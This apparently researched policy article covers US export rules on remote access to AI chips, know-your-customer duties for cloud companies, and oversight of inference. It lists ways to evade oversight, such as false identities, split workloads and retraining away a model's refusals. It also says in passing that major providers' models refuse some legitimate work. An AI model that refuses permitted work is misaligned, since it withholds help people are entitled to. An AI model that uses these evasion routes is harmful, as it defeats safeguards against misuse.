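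Both bills respond to a gap in US export controls, which restrict shipments of the best AI chips to China but long allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips outside China. The Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), decided in 2009 that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The gap got more attention after Moonshot released Kimi K3. By August 2026, a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

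BIS then narrowed the gap without waiting for Congress. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center that will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already do this have 90 days to get a license. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. The requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

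The rule thus introduces customer checks through the supply of chips. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) had already set a similar condition for certain licenses to ship chips to China itself, requiring the recipient to apply "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

Unlike the 2024 proposal, the November rule covers running models as well as training them. But it is meant to limit what companies from particular countries can do with American chips, and it does not require anyone to look for misuse by other customers.

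### Why start with the cloud company

Customer checks for computing power are modeled on banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their clients are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government apply such rules to cloud companies. Customers who use more than a set amount of computing power would have to identify themselves. The cloud company would keep records, watch for fraud and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government.

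Egan and Heim's main argument is that renting out chips through the cloud is easier to control than selling them. Once a chip has left the country, the government cannot take it back or decide what its owner does with it. A cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut off access at any time. They therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, because they thought those customers would turn to other suppliers and the US would lose both business and information.

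Heim and several colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, summarizes the four roles they proposed for compute providers:

- As securers, they protect models and data centers from theft and attack.
- As record-keepers, they store information that the government may need later.
- As verifiers, they check whether customers are doing what they claim.
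- As enforcers, they refuse or withdraw service when a customer breaks the rules.

A cloud company already has much of the information it needs for record-keeping. It has the customer's account name and payment details for billing. It also bills by the chip-hour, and multiplying chip-hours by the chip's speed gives the maximum number of operations the customer could have run. Egan and Heim argue that a scheme based on this information would not sacrifice privacy, because the company collects it anyway.

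Verification is harder, because a bill for 10,000 chip-hours does not show what the chips did.

### Telling training from inference, and harm from harmless use

Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The chips work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results, which causes heavy traffic between machines and fairly steady power use. A cloud company can measure both without reading the customer's data.

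A public inference service looks different because it can run on smaller, independent groups of chips, requests keep arriving from outside, and the load rises and falls with the time of day. These physical differences help distinguish inference from training, but not perfectly. Part of modern training consists of having a model write many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and a customer could also try to disguise one as the other.

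Harmful and harmless inference do not differ in this way. With DeepSeek-V3, processing a 1,000-token prompt takes about 74 trillion operations whether the prompt is about baking bread or making nerve gas. The chips read the same weights and use about the same power. Only the text differs. The cloud company normally cannot see that text, and even a host may find it hard to judge.

Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme but thought overseeing it might become useful later. Ansari points out that customer checks for training involve large, identifiable customers with long jobs. A provider that checks individual requests has to deal with huge numbers of small ones, many sent by other programs.

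### Six places to look

Ansari identifies 20 ways to govern AI at the inference stage and divides them into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the necessary technology commercially, but this shows only that the technology exists. Ansari finds that the methods work against users with limited skills if the host cooperates, but that none is adequate against a host with the resources of a state.

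These are mostly one person's ratings, based on evidence from four vendors. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and gave five the same rating.

Whether a method is useful also depends on who can apply it. Each party between the user and the chip sees something different:

| Where | What it can see | What it can stop | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | Prompts and answers, including those of local models | Known harmful requests, unapproved software | Modify the software or use another device |
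| Application | Conversations and accounts within one product | A request or a user | Use another application or go straight to a host |
| Aggregator | The customer's account and traffic to many hosts | Access to all those hosts through its service | Buy from a host directly |
| Host | Prompts, answers and the model's internal calculations | A request, an account or a whole model | Change hosts, steal a key or rent GPUs |
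| Cloud company renting out GPUs | Who pays, chip-hours, power use and network traffic | All of a customer's computing on its machines | Use a false identity, split the work or go abroad |
| Chip and its maker | The first buyer, and whatever the hardware can measure and report | New sales, or some uses if the chip has suitable controls | Buy secondhand, smuggle chips or use a rival's |

The company that hosts a model is best placed to see misuse, unless it runs an encrypted service like Apple's. But anyone with open weights and a few thousand dollars can host a model themselves. If they rent servers, the cloud company can still act, but it can't see the conversations. Someone who buys the hardware doesn't need a cloud company.

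Open weights also weaken the protections inside the model. Ansari notes that retraining can remove these protections, while controls outside the model can stay in place. For example, a user who trains a model to stop refusing requests would still have to get past a host's filters, unless they run the model themselves.

The table treats the parties as separate companies, but Google, for example, fills several of these roles. A rule for cloud companies could therefore give Google access to very different information depending on whether a customer uses Gemini or rents a bare machine.

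### What a size threshold misses

Legal thresholds for AI have mostly been based on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. Ansari found that neither these rules nor the emerging British ones impose any duty based on the computing power used for inference.

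BIS's November rule uses a different kind of threshold, based on how much computing power a customer has available rather than how much it has used. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals

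12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or 95 eight-GPU servers. The last column below shows how long the same chips would take to reach the EU threshold if they trained a model instead, at 40% of their official speed:

| Use | GPUs | Share of the BIS threshold | Time to 10^25 training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large model for a small group | 8 | 1% | 100 years |
| The smallest efficient DeepSeek-style service | 250 | 33% | 3 years |
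| The BIS threshold itself | 760 | 100% | 13 months |
| DeepSeek's whole service in February 2025 | 1,800 | 240% | 5 months |

A single server is far below either limit, and in practice it would do far less arithmetic than the table implies. If 16 people each received 20 tokens per second from DeepSeek-V3 without a pause, writing their answers would take about 13,000 years to reach 10^25 operations. Yet a server like this rents for about $2,700 a week and could run a model capable of helping with a cyberattack.

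A large commercial service could also stay under the BIS threshold. Based on DeepSeek's 2025 figures, 760 GPUs could generate about 490 billion tokens a week. That is enough to give seven million people 20 answers of 500 tokens each a day, if their questions arrive at a steady rate.

Because inference does not need all its chips in one place, a company could also put one group of 250 GPUs in each of several data centers and lose little efficiency. BIS tries to prevent this by adding up the computing power in "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance work as a single system. Data centers without such links count separately. A company that sends its own users to several unconnected data centers might stay below the limit in each, unless BIS treats dividing users this way as a link.

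AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm expects Chinese developers may respond by training in China and running inference overseas. The size of an efficient inference service makes this plausible.

Lowering the threshold would catch smaller users but also produce many reports about harmless customers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 15 million H100s, enough for 1.9 million eight-GPU servers. If a different customer rented each server, and 100 of those customers were planning serious harm, only one report in 19,000 would concern a dangerous customer. The reports would also contain little to help officials find those 100.

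Checking customers' identities at this scale is more realistic than reporting on all of them, since banks check far more people. The checks would mainly help after an attack. If investigators traced the attack to a rented server, the cloud company could tell them who had paid for the server. This would help less against an attacker who had stolen an account or used a front company, and a state espionage group could probably do either.

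### Constitutional objections in the United States

To find misuse before an attack, a government would need access to what customers do with the machines. Lu argues that US law may not allow this, because the Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and the First Amendment protects speech.

The Fourth Amendment limits the government, not private companies, so a cloud company can generally inspect its own systems for its own reasons. But if it monitors customers only because the government requires it to, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and the monitoring as a government search. A host such as Anthropic has its own reasons to look for misuse. A company that rents out GPUs and promises not to look at customers' data would find it harder to argue that it was monitoring them for its own reasons.

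The government could reply that customers have already given their data to the company. Under the US third-party doctrine, people often lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily share with a business. Lu thinks the doctrine may apply to records of computing use but not to encrypted content, because a customer who encrypts data has tried to keep it from the company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers hold their own encryption keys and use confidential computing. Agreeing to a company's terms of service may count as consent to a search, but only if the terms are clear and specific enough.

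The First Amendment objection concerns what the government can make the company say or write. Lu thinks the government can probably require the company to report routine facts, such as the amount of processing power used or the length of a training run. Requiring the company to judge whether a customer's model is dangerous is more doubtful. Lu thinks an order to build a tool for decrypting customers' data would probably be unconstitutional, because courts can treat computer code as speech and the order would force the company to produce it.

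By this reasoning, testing a model's capabilities was a riskier part of the 2024 proposal than collecting the customer's name and payment details. Lu recommends narrow rules that protect privacy.

The article is mainly about training, but the objections should be at least as strong for inference, because prompts can contain medical questions, legal problems and private messages. The objections are weaker for foreigners outside the United States, whom the Fourth Amendment protects much less. The 2024 proposal covered only those customers, so it might have survived a challenge that would defeat the same rule applied to Americans.

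The facts that the government can most easily demand will probably be the least useful for detecting harmful inference. A cloud company can report how many chip-hours a customer used without reading anyone's conversations, but that figure doesn't show whether the use was harmful.

### Hosts outside US jurisdiction

A customer can also avoid American checks by using a host in another country. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, which gives US law unusual reach. But the other 29% is equivalent to about 540,000 eight-GPU servers, and a customer needs only one to run a model privately. Much of that capacity is outside the United States.

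BIS extends its reach by regulating the chips wherever they go. Under the November rule, a foreign data center may need a license if it starts renting a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, even if it bought its chips for another purpose. BIS also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with American parents are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting requirements. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with further restrictions on chips and imports.

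Nvidia began restricting its overseas partners before the rule came out. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes a quota under which at least 51% must be non-Chinese. It also reports that a rack of B300 chips had reached $2.8 million on the black market.

These measures affect large companies. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or canceled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Small buyers are harder to stop. Nanos and colleagues say their data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China anyway. According to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, thousands of B300s reportedly went up for resale after the rule took effect, and a vendor in Shenzhen told a newspaper that he also sold to Russians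 and Iranians.

Other governments could adopt the same customer checks, as Egan and Heim hoped. But hosts in countries without them would gain customers who wanted to avoid the checks, and China has little reason to enforce American rules on its own cloud companies.

### Restricting the model instead of the customer

On 20 November 2026, the day after the BIS rule took effect, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that instead addresses which models American companies use, regardless of who their customers are or where the chips are located. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes the report.

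The chairmen found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customize. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing better American open models.

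Such a ban would be easier to enforce than a search for harmful prompts. A federal contractor can promise not to use certain models and lose the contract if it breaks the promise, so nobody has to monitor conversations. Contractors would still need to know which models are in the products they buy, because a coding tool may run on a customized Chinese model under another name.

The ban would not stop someone from deliberately misusing a model on a private server. It also addresses a different danger than the export rule does. An American company can run DeepSeek's model on its own machines without sending any data to China, so the remaining worries are problems in the model itself, such as hidden flaws or a political slant, and dependence on Chinese developers for the next version.

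A ban would reduce the choice of models for the companies it covers more than one would expect from the number of hosts. Four Chinese developers produce most of the open-weight models that come close to the best closed ones. The main American alternatives are Meta's Muse Spark Open and OpenAI's older GPT-OSS models, so many contractors would probably buy a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead. Those companies monitor use more closely than most small hosts do, but they also refuse some legitimate work, and in July Hugging Face fell back on a Chinese model, GLM 5.2.
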